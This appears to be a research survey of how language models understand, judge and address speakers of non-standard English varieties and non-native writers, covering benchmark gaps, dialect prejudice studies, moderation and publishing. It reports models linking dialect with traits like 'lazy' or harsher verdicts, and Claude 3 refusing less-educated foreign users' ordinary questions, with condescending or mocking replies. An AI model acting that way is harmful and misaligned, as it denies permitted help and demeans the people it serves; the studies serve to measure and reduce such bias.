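| o1-preview | 89.2% | 86.6% | −2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% | −5.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9% | 48.0% | −0.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.8% | 56.2% | −6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3% | 59.9% | −6.4 |

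About four-fifths of GPT-4o's gap comes from planning problems, in which the model has to work out how long a set of tasks will take. It solved 188 of the 240 problems in American English and 75 in African American English. When told to think step by step, it solved 183 in American English and 159 in African American English. It probably understood many of the problems it failed, but without the instruction it did not work through them properly.

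Lin and colleagues also told models to restate the question in standard English before answering. This generally improved scores, but the models still scored lower on the African American English versions than they did on the standard American English versions without this step. The answers also became longer and so cost more to produce.

The researchers then applied grammatical rules to the American questions to see whether this would have the same effect. Scores fell as the rules added more features, but even the versions with the most features lowered scores less than the speakers' versions did. One reason is that speakers changed whole phrases as well as grammar. For example, GPT-4o took "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general statement and missed that it specified the function's name.

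Some of the speakers' versions may also have been less precise. One uses "wrap it up" where the American version uses "encode the answer", and Lin and colleagues mention unclear references to quantities in the mathematics problems. A person who hadn't seen the original might misunderstand these too. No group of human readers attempted both versions, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from dialect and how much from vagueness.

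### When the model acts on a request

A model that works as an agent, using tools to send emails or change a calendar, can misread a request and do the wrong thing or nothing at all. Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, tested email assistants on requests in four varieties of English. They rewrote the requests with Multi-VALUE but kept details such as usernames, addresses and times unchanged.

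The main model tested was GPT-5.6 Terra. One test consisted of 400 questions about an archive of emails. The other two, ToolTalk and WorkBench, required the model to carry out tasks. The table shows its score on the original requests and the change for each variety, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Request | Email questions | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
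| Original | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indian English | −3.9* | −14.7* | −1.9 |
| Singaporean English | −2.6* | −8.7* | −7.0* |
| Black South African English | −2.7* | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7* | −6.8 | −0.4 |

Failure to find the right email explains less than half of the losses on the email questions. Across the four varieties, the assistant's rate of correct answers was 3.0 points lower, while its rate of finding the right email was only 0.9 points lower.

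The losses on tasks were larger but less consistent. ToolTalk has only 50 conversations, so a loss of 14.7 points amounts to about seven of them. It is also strict, because a conversation succeeds only if the agent takes every required action and no wrong one. On WorkBench, which has 90 tasks, only Singaporean English made a significant difference.

Other changes in wording lowered scores as much as dialect did. On ToolTalk, scores fell by 13.9 points when requests were formal and by 22.4 when they were indirect. With these two styles, the agents mostly left out required actions and did not take more wrong ones. Chen and colleagues did not do the same analysis for dialect, so it is unclear whether an agent given an Indian manager's request would more often leave out required actions or take wrong ones. They also tested each change separately, so the losses from formality and dialect might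 add up in a formal email in Indian English, or they might overlap.

Chen and colleagues deliberately set the rules in these tests to full density, so every feature documented for a variety appears wherever it can. They describe this as a worst case, and few people write to an assistant that way.

### How realistic the dialect is

Text generated by rules is often unlike anything speakers would write. Oh and colleagues ran the same road-trip advice through several tools, apparently to convert it to Australian English. In the original, roadside restaurants are often "your best bet" for home-cooked meals. Multi-VALUE turned this into "your most good bet authentic, home-cooked meals". Trans-EnV produced "goodest bet" and added a stray "but" at the end of the sentence. In an Irish example, Trans-EnV began a question with "Thou have any tips", which Irish annotators called archaic. Lee and colleagues'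 own paper on Trans-EnV includes a mathematics problem about "66 fishs".

The new ratings that Oh and colleagues collected matched the atlas for only about a third of the features. Some atlas entries are also too general. "Second person plural pronoun other than *you*" covers both "y'all" and "youse", so a tool that uses the atlas can give an Australian the Texan "y'all".

Errors can also remove information. One instruction in *Trans-EnV* was meant to change only the tense of a verb, but its example also dropped the word "yesterday". A model that followed the example could turn "It rained on Monday" into "It has rained", which would make a question that depended on the day impossible to answer.

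Native speakers preferred text from Oh and colleagues' method to text from *Trans-EnV* in about 99% of side-by-side comparisons. The researchers ran this comparison to promote their method, but the margin is too large to dismiss. Dialect text written by models can also be better than text produced by rules. Native speakers rated samples from *EnDive* at least 6 out of 7 for fluency.

The choice of variety matters too. The "Singaporean English" in these tests is the colloquial variety, which differs greatly from the standard English of a Singaporean newspaper. A Singaporean who uses the colloquial variety with friends may well use standard English with an email assistant.

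Exaggerated grammar probably makes the losses look larger than they would be for ordinary messages, since scores fell as Lin and colleagues added features. But rules that change only grammar can't test whether a model understands local words such as "prepone". Local words and phrases seem to have caused much of the difficulty in the speakers' versions, so leaving them out makes the losses look smaller. Nobody has measured which error is larger, so the losses of one to three points on exam questions are a rough guide at best. They are more relevant to someone whose grammar differs a lot from the standard than to a Nigerian journalist who writes standard English with a few local words.

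### Larger and newer models

Larger models are not reliably better at handling dialect. In Lin and colleagues' results, Llama 3 8B scored 0.9 points lower on dialect questions, while Llama 3 70B scored 6.6 points lower. The smaller model failed about half of the questions in both varieties, so it had fewer correct answers to lose. Newer models did not always do better, as GPT-4o's score dropped more than those of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

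Training a model to reason before it answers seems to help more. The early reasoning model o1-preview lost less than a quarter as much accuracy as GPT-4o. Even so, its error rate rose from 10.8% to 13.4%, so a speaker of African American English would get about a quarter more wrong answers. Lee and colleagues also found that reasoning models were generally more robust, though not on WinoGrande.

The newest results give little reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve. Chen and colleagues compared three models from 2026 on the email questions and ToolTalk. GPT-5.6 Terra had the highest scores on the original requests, but dialect made a statistically significant difference to its results in six of eight comparisons. It did so in four of eight for GPT-5.4 mini and in none for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model. These counts don't show how many points each model lost. None of these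 studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Recognizing the variety

Sometimes a model has to know the user's variety of English to understand a word. Every word in the British customer's order for red pants is familiar, so an assistant that buys trousers instead of underwear has no reason to ask. In a longer conversation, the assistant could have caught the mistake from other words, such as "colour" or "car park".

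Oh and colleagues tested whether models pick up such clues. They gave 17 models conversations of one to eight turns (a turn is a message and its reply) and asked them to choose among nine national varieties. The best models were right about 70% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1, from 2025, recognized Canadian English in 33% of cases and labeled it American in 31%. Qwen3 235B, a Chinese model, recognized it in 15% and labeled it American in 69%.

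Models tended to mislabel Canadian and Philippine English as American, and Irish, Scottish and Indian English as British. This bias was stronger in smaller models, and accuracy generally rose with size until it leveled off among the largest. Giving models time to reason also helped.

A short conversation may fit several varieties, and the test accepts any of them. Always answering "British" would therefore score 37% on one-turn conversations but only 26% on eight-turn ones, which contain more clues. On the conversations with the most dialect grammar, every model with fewer than 8 billion parameters did worse than it would have by always answering "British".

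Oh and colleagues suggest that failing to recognize a variety leads to many of the other failures, but they did not test this. If a Canadian asks an assistant to buy "pants", an assistant that mistakes them for an American will still buy the right clothes, because both countries use the word for trousers. The same mistake would matter more if the Canadian asked about income tax and received American rules. A model can also understand "prepone the meeting" without being able to tell that the writer is from India.

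Only one of the tests used text that nobody had written or altered for a benchmark. Oh and colleagues took conversation transcripts from the International Corpus of English for five varieties, and personal letters for American English. They removed passages with obvious clues such as "Sydney" or the name of Nigeria's currency. Qwen3 8B, a fairly small model, named the right variety 38.9% of the time on average, compared with 31% to 34% on the synthetic conversations, so artificial text doesn't fully explain its weakness. It recognized 62.5% of the American passages, 44.1% of the Indian, 27.3% of the Nigerian and 11.2% of the Australian.

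After training on the synthetic conversations, the model's average on the natural text rose to 58.3%, and its score for Indian English doubled to 89.7%. Even if synthetic dialect is a poor imitation of real dialect, it can evidently teach a model something about it. Irish English was the exception, falling from 31.2% to 29.2%. The trained model often took the word "wee" as a sign of Scottish English, although the Irish use it too. Some of its other errors were also understandable, such as labeling Australian conversations British because of features the two varieties share.

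That test measures recognition, and none of these studies includes a comparable test of understanding. Researchers could build one by collecting requests speakers typed for their own purposes and asking the same people to write a standard version of each. A model would answer both versions, and where the answers differed, the writer could say which one fit what they meant.

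## How models judge and address speakers of other varieties

A model that interprets a message correctly may still rate the writer as less intelligent than someone who said the same thing in Standard American English, and it may reply condescendingly. Comprehension tests can't detect either problem because they score only whether the answer is right.

### The matched-guise method

Linguists study attitudes to speech with the matched-guise technique, in which people hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, describe an earlier study that took a similar approach outside the laboratory. A caller who spoke three dialects phoned the same American landlords in each. In mostly white areas, the caller got far fewer appointments when speaking African American or Chicano English.

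Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the technique for language models. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English, so that "they be feelin too real" was paired with "they feel too real". They inserted each version into a sentence such as "A person who says ... tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. They then compared the two probabilities:

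log ratio = ln(probability after African American English ÷ probability after Standard American English)

If "lazy" has a probability of 3% after the first version and 2% after the second, the log ratio is ln 1.5, or 0.41. A positive average across the tweets means the model links the adjective with African American English. The prompt never mentions race, so Hofmann and colleagues call this covert prejudice. They measured overt prejudice by asking the models about African Americans directly.

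### Traits, jobs and verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models, the newest of which was GPT-4, and found that the models' associations with African Americans, when asked directly, were the opposite of their associations with African American English. An earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the adjectives. Asked directly, GPT-4 linked African Americans with "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant", but the adjectives it linked most strongly with African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Researchers have surveyed Americans' racial stereotypes several times since 1933, and the models' associations with African American English were closest to the 1933 answers.

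The models also linked African American English with jobs such as cook and guard, and Standard American English with jobs such as professor and economist. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standard American English. When the defendant was guilty of first-degree murder, they chose a death sentence over life in prison for 27.7% of African American English users and 22.8% of Standard American English users.

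These trials differ greatly from real court cases. A model that convicts 62.1% of people because of an unrelated tweet has no sensible basis for either verdict. Hofmann and colleagues also counted whichever verdict had the higher probability, however narrow the margin, and they acknowledge that the details of the tasks are "constructed". The experiment shows that dialect can change a decision when a model has no other information to use. A real case file would contain other evidence, which might or might not outweigh the effect of dialect.

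Larger models processed African American English better than smaller ones but were more covertly prejudiced against its speakers. Training on human feedback, a form of post-training, didn't fix this prejudice either. GPT-3.5, which had such training, showed much weaker overt stereotypes than GPT-3, which had none. Its covert stereotypes had a strength of 0.187, compared with 0.153 for GPT-3, but the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison involves only one pair of models. Hofmann and colleagues suggest a plausible reason for the pattern: developers filter out open racism, but their feedback data don't teach models to treat dialects equally.

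### Newer models

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) contains the broadest test of newer models. Törnberg asked 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts, each in both varieties. The table shows how the share of "yes" answers changed, in percentage points, when the text was in African American English.

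| Question | Average change | Models with a change in this direction | Models with a significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77.4 | 19 | 19 |
| Educated speaker | −68.8 | 19 | 19 |
| Hireable | −30.5 | 19 | 14 |
| Intelligent | −17.9 | 16 | 11 |
| Self-disciplined | −14.8 | 16 | 9 |
| Angry | +15.3 | 19 | 9 |

The lower ratings for intelligence are better evidence of prejudice than the lower ratings for professional tone, though they are less than a quarter as large. Professional tone is partly a matter of style, and many human readers would also call "ain't" unprofessional in a job application. That convention may be unfair, but a model can report it without any hidden association between the dialect and the writer's abilities.

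When Törnberg also tested names, all 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically white names, by an average of 3.1 points. He suggests that developers corrected the kind of hiring bias that auditors check most often, but not the bias against dialect. If so, a company that tested its hiring software only by swapping names could wrongly conclude that the software had no racial bias.

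The size of the effect depends on how researchers present the texts. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate the same collection of paired tweets for 12 traits. The differences were mostly small to moderate when a model saw one tweet at a time, and larger when it saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect grew by about 52%. Kondapally and colleagues compare this to ranking job candidates, but two candidates seldom say the same thing. When two texts differ only in dialect, asking a model to rate them together encourages it to rate the dialect.

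Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often widened the gap. Hofmann and colleagues found that overt prejudice was weaker, but their overt test named a race rather than a dialect. Training may have taught models to avoid negative statements about African Americans without changing how they respond to the name of a dialect.

Forced choices can also exaggerate a weak association. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 15 sentences, each written in both African American English and the standard variety. The model had to choose whether the writer was a software engineer or a janitor. It chose janitor for 14 of the African American English sentences and 8 of the standard ones. A sentence like "I'm just trying to get by" fits either job, but the model had no third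 option. Some pairs also differed in more than dialect. For example, "I am exhausted" became "I be tired as hell". Two smaller models showed little or no difference on this question.

The bias can be reduced, though not reliably. Ullasci and colleagues told Claude to reason step by step about whether dialect had influenced its answer, which reduced the bias as scored by another model. Kondapally and colleagues trained a small Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. This narrowed the gap for about half of the traits when the model was given one tweet at a time, but had mixed results when it was given two together.

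### Nigerian English and German dialects

Abdullah and Orji extended the method to Standard Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin. They added versions in both to 260 of the same paired tweets and measured how ten open models described the speaker when judging them as a possible tenant, neighbor or roommate. The models linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with different negative adjectives. For a neighbor, the adjective that rose most was "shady" for African American English and "foreign" for Pidgin.

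Models chose fewer negative adjectives for Standard Nigerian English than for Standard American English in all three roles. Abdullah and Orji conclude that models penalize it in neighbors and roommates, but this appears to be a mistake. Their overall score averages positive and negative adjectives together, so a fall in negative adjectives lowers the score even though it favors the speaker. A Nigerian journalist who writes standard English may therefore face little of this prejudice. But a language model wrote the Nigerian versions, and the standard ones may have done well because they were more formal than the tweets they were based on.

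The effects were also small. When Abdullah and Orji replaced the dialect sentences with trivial facts, such as whether a person likes red or blue, the scores still shifted, only modestly less than they had with dialect. Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely as descriptions of a roommate, whereas a consistent stereotype would have raised one and lowered the other.

The evidence from German is stronger. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) paired each of 350 Wikipedia texts in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, with a standard German version. They told ten models that one writer had produced the dialect text and another the standard text. In one task, the models assigned adjectives to the two writers. In another, they made decisions such as which writer should visit a careers stall for psychiatrists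 and which should visit one for farmworkers.

A stereotypical decision scored +1 and the opposite scored −1, so an unbiased model would average 0. GPT-5 Mini averaged 0.91 on decisions related to education, so it followed the stereotype more than 95% of the time. The score is this extreme partly because the model had to send one writer to each stall, and even a slight preference can decide every case if the model applies it consistently.

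To check whether the models were only reacting to unfamiliar spelling, Bui and colleagues also scrambled the standard texts by changing about half the words. The bias against real dialect was generally stronger than the bias against scrambled text. As in English, the bias tended to be stronger in larger models and when the prompt named the dialect. Models usually placed dialect writers in the countryside, which may partly reflect where many speakers live, but that can't explain why they also called them careless.

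### Recommendations

A model can also use dialect to guess what someone wants. In *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026) gave six models lists of 100 Indian and 100 American restaurants and asked for the best 20. Llama 3.1 70B recommended 3.78 more Indian restaurants when the request was in Indian English than when it was in Southern American English, and 5.9 more when the request mixed Hindi and English. The larger of two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b, showed no significant difference between dialects.

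Some users might like these suggestions, but an Indian manager visiting Chicago who wants a burger would see fewer places that serve one, and probably wouldn't know why. The wording may also have affected the results, because the requests were not exact translations. For example, a question about "a good place to eat" became a request for "tasty food" in the mixed version.

### How speakers rated the replies

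Chatbot users rarely ask a model to judge them, so replies to ordinary messages are better evidence of how models treat people. Fleisig and colleagues, who also found that GPT-3.5 dropped most features of other Englishes, asked native speakers of ten varieties to rate replies to messages in their own variety. Compared with replies to standard American and British English, replies to the other eight varieties scored 19% worse for stereotyping, 25% for demeaning content, 15% for condescension and 9% for comprehension. The raters used five-point scales, so a 25% difference could mean an average of 2.5 instead of 2.

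Speakers of African American English were an exception, since they did not find replies to their own variety more stereotyping than replies to the standard varieties. A model can therefore link a dialect with negative adjectives in a test even when the link is not obvious in friendly conversation.

Each variety had its own group of at least 11 raters, so some of the gap may come from differences in how groups use a rating scale. The raters came from an online platform whose users live mostly in Europe and North America, so many of the raters who spoke Nigerian or Singaporean English probably lived abroad. The messages also differed, with Reddit posts for the two standard varieties and personal letters for several of the others.

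Fleisig and colleagues then told the models to match the style and tone of each message. GPT-3.5's replies became 9% more stereotyping across all ten varieties, and the raters thought it understood the messages less well. GPT-4's imitations scored 10% better for comprehension than GPT-3.5's but 18% worse for stereotyping. Stereotyping was 39% worse for standard American and British English and 14% worse for the eight other varieties, so GPT-4 narrowed the gap mainly by doing worse on the standard varieties. The researchers tested GPT-4 only with the instruction to imitate, so the 18% figure doesn't apply to its ordinary replies.

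Individual reactions varied widely. One Nigerian speaker was "glad chatgpt is almost thinking and responding like people like me", while a Singaporean found one exaggerated reply "slightly cringeworthy". *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026), a later study that included GPT-4o mini, found that models writing in the variety still produced stereotypes, but in an extremely positive tone.

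### Hiring, grading and moderation

Most of these experiments ask models to judge imaginary people in a form that no employer or landlord would use. Törnberg's questions are closer to real use, because researchers already use models to label large collections of text in this way. A study that used one of these models to measure anger in social media posts could report that Black users were angrier than white users, even if the two groups differed only in dialect.

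*Invisible Filters* (2025) used a more realistic hiring task, in which a model acted as a recruiter and scored anonymized transcripts of practice interviews. Indian transcripts scored lower than British ones on all four measures. But the Indian and British transcripts came from different people, so the answers may have differed in content as well as in the variety of English.

The limited evidence on grading is more reassuring. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics* (2025) cites an earlier study in which bias in GPT-4's essay scores did not vary significantly with students' first language. But that result concerns learners of English and may not apply to students who write in African American English.

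Moderation software is the clearest example of a tool already in use. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a widely used model that scores how toxic a text is, and found that its average score was 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard English. The effect on users depends on the threshold a platform sets for removing posts. For example, a rise in a post's score from 0.2 to 0.36 would lead to its removal if the threshold were 0.3, but not if it were 0.5.

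Some wrongful removals stem more from particular words than from dialect in general. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested moderation systems on slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed. Agreement was often no better than chance, and the errors affected Black users most. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. Eight of its 13 errors on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. When the researchers used the same sentences for every group, the gap shrank to 3.6 percentage points.

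## What non-native writers of English get from models

If a Korean engineer asks a chatbot in imperfect English to write an email, the result will usually have correct spelling and grammar. A fluent colleague asking for the same email may still get a better one, because a model has less information to work with when a request is vague or hard to follow. The engineer also may not know every word in the reply.

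### How fluency changes the answer

To find out which weaknesses in a prompt matter, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, built a dataset called FABLE. They started from requests that people had typed to chatbots in Chinese, all for writing tasks such as emails, summaries and stories. A language model then translated the requests into English at set levels of skill, from 1 to 4, on five dimensions:

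- content, or how relevant and well developed the ideas are
- organization
- vocabulary
- language use, which mostly means grammar
- mechanics, such as spelling and punctuation

One request, written at the lowest level on all five, begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". In the version at the highest level, the friend is going to introduce Chinese "cuisine" to "classmates".

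The dataset contains 190,911 English prompts. Zhou and colleagues gave the same 5,000 of them to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and had another model rate each answer from 1 to 5.

Spelling and grammar mistakes in the prompts did not consistently increase mistakes in the answers. But the answers mirrored the prompts' content, organization and vocabulary, so a poorly organized request tended to get a poorly organized answer. The evidence for mirroring comes from three fairly small models outside the 34, and the analysis did not control for the type of task or the length of the prompt. A simple answer may be appropriate, for example, when someone writes a bare request for a two-line note.

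Better prompts also got better answers. Each additional point in a prompt's score on a dimension went with an answer rating 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. This analysis left out organization because it overlapped too much with the other dimensions.

The effect of a single step is small, but the steps add up. If the smallest of the four effects is 0.04 and the largest is 0.14, their total is between 0.26 and 0.46. A writer one level lower in all four dimensions would lose more than the 0.21 points that a model gains, on average, from being ten times larger. The gap between the bottom and the top of all four scales would be about 0.8 to 1.4 points.

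Zhou and colleagues conclude that surface mistakes matter less than vocabulary and the way ideas are presented. Their ratings only partly support this, because mechanics and content had larger effects than vocabulary and grammar. A misspelled word may not reappear in the answer, but it could still cause the model to misinterpret the request.

There are several reasons to treat the size of these effects with caution:

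- The content score partly measures how much the user said. A learner can give full details in broken English, and a native speaker can write "make this better".
- The rating model saw a clean translation of the Chinese request, not the prompt that the other models had answered. If a clumsy translation dropped a word limit, a model could lose marks for ignoring a limit it never saw. People who checked 100 translations gave them 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, so such losses were probably small, but so are the effects.
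- The ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with the average of two human raters, which is moderate. Random errors would largely cancel out over thousands of answers, whereas a consistent taste for a certain style would not.
- A machine wrote all the prompts from Chinese originals, and real learners with other first languages make different mistakes.

Zhou and colleagues also compared pairs of similar Chinese requests translated at different levels, again using the three smaller models. Requests with better content, vocabulary and mechanics still got better answers. Organization made almost no difference, and requests with better grammar got slightly worse answers. Grammar therefore seems unlikely to cause the gap, although it may be what learners worry about most.

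Results for editing and personal writing, which includes emails, depended less on the prompt's content and vocabulary than results for other tasks, so the engineer's email may suffer less than the overall figures suggest. The study covers only a model's first reply. The engineer could ask for changes, but that would take time and more writing in English.

### Prompts that people wrote themselves

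The gap was much smaller when real people wrote the prompts. *Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2024) collected 12,519 prompts from 124 native and non-native speakers. In a typical task, participants saw the answer the model should reach and wrote a prompt for it in their own words.

The table gives each model's accuracy. Objective tasks had one right answer. In the subjective task, the model had to guess the rating the writer of a food review had in mind. The middle column shows accuracy on objective tasks when the system prompt told the model to respond as if to a non-native speaker.

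| Model | Objective, native | Objective, non-native | Objective, non-native, model told | Subjective, native | Subjective, non-native |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 82% | 81% | 81% | 76% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 93% | 93% | 77% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87% | 86% | 84% | 75% | 80% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 87% | 87% | 63% | 77% | 79% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 83% | 82% | 82% | 75% | 79% |

When models had no information about the writer, the gap on objective tasks was at most about one point, though it was still statistically significant for GPT-4o, Sonnet and Qwen. For GPT-4o, the gap meant seven wrong answers in a hundred instead of six.

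Non-native writers got better results on the subjective task. GPT-4o more often overestimated how much native speakers had liked the food, especially those who had learned English from speakers in countries such as Britain and the United States. Reusens and colleagues suggest that a cultural difference explains this. Some native speakers may write politely about food they disliked, and GPT-4o may interpret their polite wording literally.

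Models also scored better with non-native writers on text generation tasks, but this is weak evidence that those writers got better answers. The score measured how closely an answer matched the model's answer to the original prompt. In the paraphrasing task, non-native writers had stayed closer to the original sentences, which would raise the models' scores.

Most participants described their English as C1 or C2, the top two levels of the European scale, so the results are reassuring for an engineer who writes English every day at work but not for a beginner.

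### Beginners' mistakes

Newer models have done much worse on imitations of beginners' English. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three other models on prompts rewritten in the style of beginners with eight different first languages. GPT-5.2 solved 96.8% of school mathematics problems in their original form, 87.4% in the version imitating French speakers' English and 71.7% in the version imitating Arabic speakers' English. In conversation tasks, its average score fell from 4.40 out of 5 on the originals to 3.93 across the eight versions.

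Much of this loss may come from the rewriting, since a model can't solve a problem that has lost one of its numbers, however well it handles learner English. Liu and colleagues used Trans-EnV, the tool that produced "66 fishs", and checked a sample of its output by hand. Only 60% to 73% of the rewritten prompts they checked, depending on the first language, kept both the meaning and the key information.

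Damaged meaning doesn't always lower accuracy so much, though. Severe typing errors left the meaning intact in only 63% of the sampled prompts, yet GPT-5.2 solved 91.0% of the mathematics problems containing them. A model can often work out a mistyped word from context, but a missing fact is harder to recover. Liu and colleagues say that their prompts don't represent real learners, so the figures are best read as results from a stress test.

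Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, compared how spelling mistakes and unidiomatic phrasing affected translations by six models, including GPT-4o mini. They put the errors in the instructions and left the source text unchanged. Spelling mistakes lowered the quality of the translations. Phrasing typical of learners, such as "Make this text in" followed by the name of a language, made no significant difference.

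The errors mostly made models worse at following instructions. For example, a model might add comments around the translation or write in the wrong language. The choice of prompt usually mattered more than realistic mistakes in it, and errors affected short prompts less than elaborate ones. Together with the effect of mechanics in FABLE, this suggests that a learner might gain more from a spelling checker and a short, complete request than from perfect grammar.

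### When the model knows that the user is a learner

A model can also treat people differently because the prompt states or suggests that English is not their first language. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested this on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. They placed a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, some about science and others about common misconceptions. The questions stayed the same, so any change in the answers came from the biography.

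On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate when the biography described a non-native speaker. They were also less accurate for users with little education, and accuracy fell most for non-native speakers with little education. Among highly educated users, GPT-4 and Llama 3 were about equally accurate whether the biography described someone from the United States, China or Iran, but Claude was less accurate for Iranians.

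Claude also refused to answer less-educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. GPT-4 refused these users 0.03% of the time and Llama 1.83%. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's replies to less-educated users. In some of these, Claude imitated broken English. In others, it politely declined, saying the subject was outside the user's life in a "small village", although it had answered the same question for other people.

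Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies were caricatures, and few people introduce themselves before asking a science question. But an assistant that stores information from earlier conversations can have the same details without the user repeating them.

Claude 3 Sonnet's drop in accuracy in the table above is a similar case. Its accuracy also fell to 63% when Reusens and colleagues wrongly labeled native speakers as non-native, so the label rather than the English caused the drop. Sonnet had answered several questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian, apparently to be helpful, though nobody had mentioned those languages.

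Poole-Dayan and colleagues' results are old. Their paper appeared in conference proceedings in March 2026, but the three models they tested date from 2023 or 2024. No close repeat on current models seems to exist, and the related evidence is mixed.

In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) added descriptions of the user to factual questions, including some that implied a reading level. A later Claude model's accuracy depended less on the implied reading level. On biomedical questions, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 40.8% when the description implied an advanced reader and 31.0% when it implied a basic one, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 52.2% and 51.1%.

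Refusals may have become less of a problem too. *CompAIssionate Other* (2026) tested six models on posts from people in distress and found that none refused more often when the writer disclosed a marginalized identity. But it did not test the effect of proficiency in English, and a model might handle a post from someone in distress more carefully than a chemistry question.

In *StabilityBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations with GPT-5, Gemini and Mistral models in which users revealed details such as their first language before asking a health question. In some cases, more than 17% of the answers that were good without the preceding conversation became clearly worse with it. This figure leaves out answers that improved, and the researchers can't tell whether the users' backgrounds or simply the longer conversations caused the decline. Repeating the conversations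 with simulated native speakers, with everything else unchanged, would help to separate the two.

### Help with publishing

Imperfect English puts researchers at a disadvantage. About 98% of scientific publications are in English, according to The Scholarly Kitchen. It also describes an experiment in which readers rated the scientific quality of abstracts higher when they were written in "native-like" English, even though the scientific content was the same. A model that corrects the English in an abstract could therefore lead readers to rate the research more highly.

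Publication records since ChatGPT's release fit this expectation. ChEnected's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) describes a study of scientists who adopted language models. De Vaan, one of the researchers, says productivity rose most in Asian countries, where many scientists are not native English speakers.

The study also found that before language models, papers written in more complex language were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Afterwards, that relationship disappeared. This may help researchers whose work is sound but whose English is plain, since elaborate prose no longer gives their competitors an advantage. But editors have also lost a clue to quality, even if it was an unfair one.

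Some of the gain in productivity may come from models' help with code, reading and first drafts rather than from better English. Scientists who took up the tools early may also have been growing more productive anyway. An experiment that gave some non-native researchers only language correction, and others no help, would show how much of the gain comes from better English.

Another study found that scientific writing started becoming more alike only after 2022. Christian Rutzer, a co-author, told Science|Business in *A study suggests AI is helping non-native English speakers write better papers* that the change could help non-native researchers, because readers judge how a paper is written as well as its content. He and his colleagues expect stronger competition, which would make life harder for weaker researchers in English-speaking countries.

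Models may help non-native writers less once reviewers learn to recognize model-assisted writing. Stanford HAI's *How Language Bias Persists in Scientific Publishing Despite AI Tools* describes research by two Stanford education scholars on this problem. Reviewers who suspect that a model helped to write a paper may guess which country its author comes from, and that guess can affect how they judge the science.

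### Reading the reply

The case for a shared standard depends on readers as well as writers, but researchers have paid much less attention to whether learners can follow what models write. *Foreign Domestic Workers' Perspectives on an LLM-Based Emotional Support tool* (2026), a small study of the chatbot Sophia, offers some evidence. Four participants, more than half the group, said they could communicate well with it in limited English. They wrote short, broken messages and were surprised at how well it understood them. One said "it can reply a long long thing that is correct."

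A long reply is less useful to someone who can't read all of it. One participant had trouble with particular English words in Sophia's answers, but the study had too few people to show how common this problem is.

Idioms could cause more trouble than single words, because a learner may know every word in "ballpark figure" and still not know that it means a rough estimate. Idioms are also where the American default matters most to non-native writers. A badly organized prompt would cause much the same problems if models wrote British English, but an idiom from baseball is likely to be harder for a reader who has never followed the game.

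No published test seems to have measured how well learners understand idiomatic American output. A simple test would give learners the same answer with and without its idioms, then ask them what the answer advised. How much the result mattered would depend on how often models use such idioms, which is still unclear.

Learners can ask for plain English, and models adjust. In Akpinar and colleagues' tests, answers to users with a lower implied reading level had simpler wording and sometimes more examples, but they were not always as accurate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.7% on very hard science questions with no description of the user, and 48.5% when the description implied a basic reading level. Some of those descriptions suggested a child, so the model may have simplified the science as well as the English.

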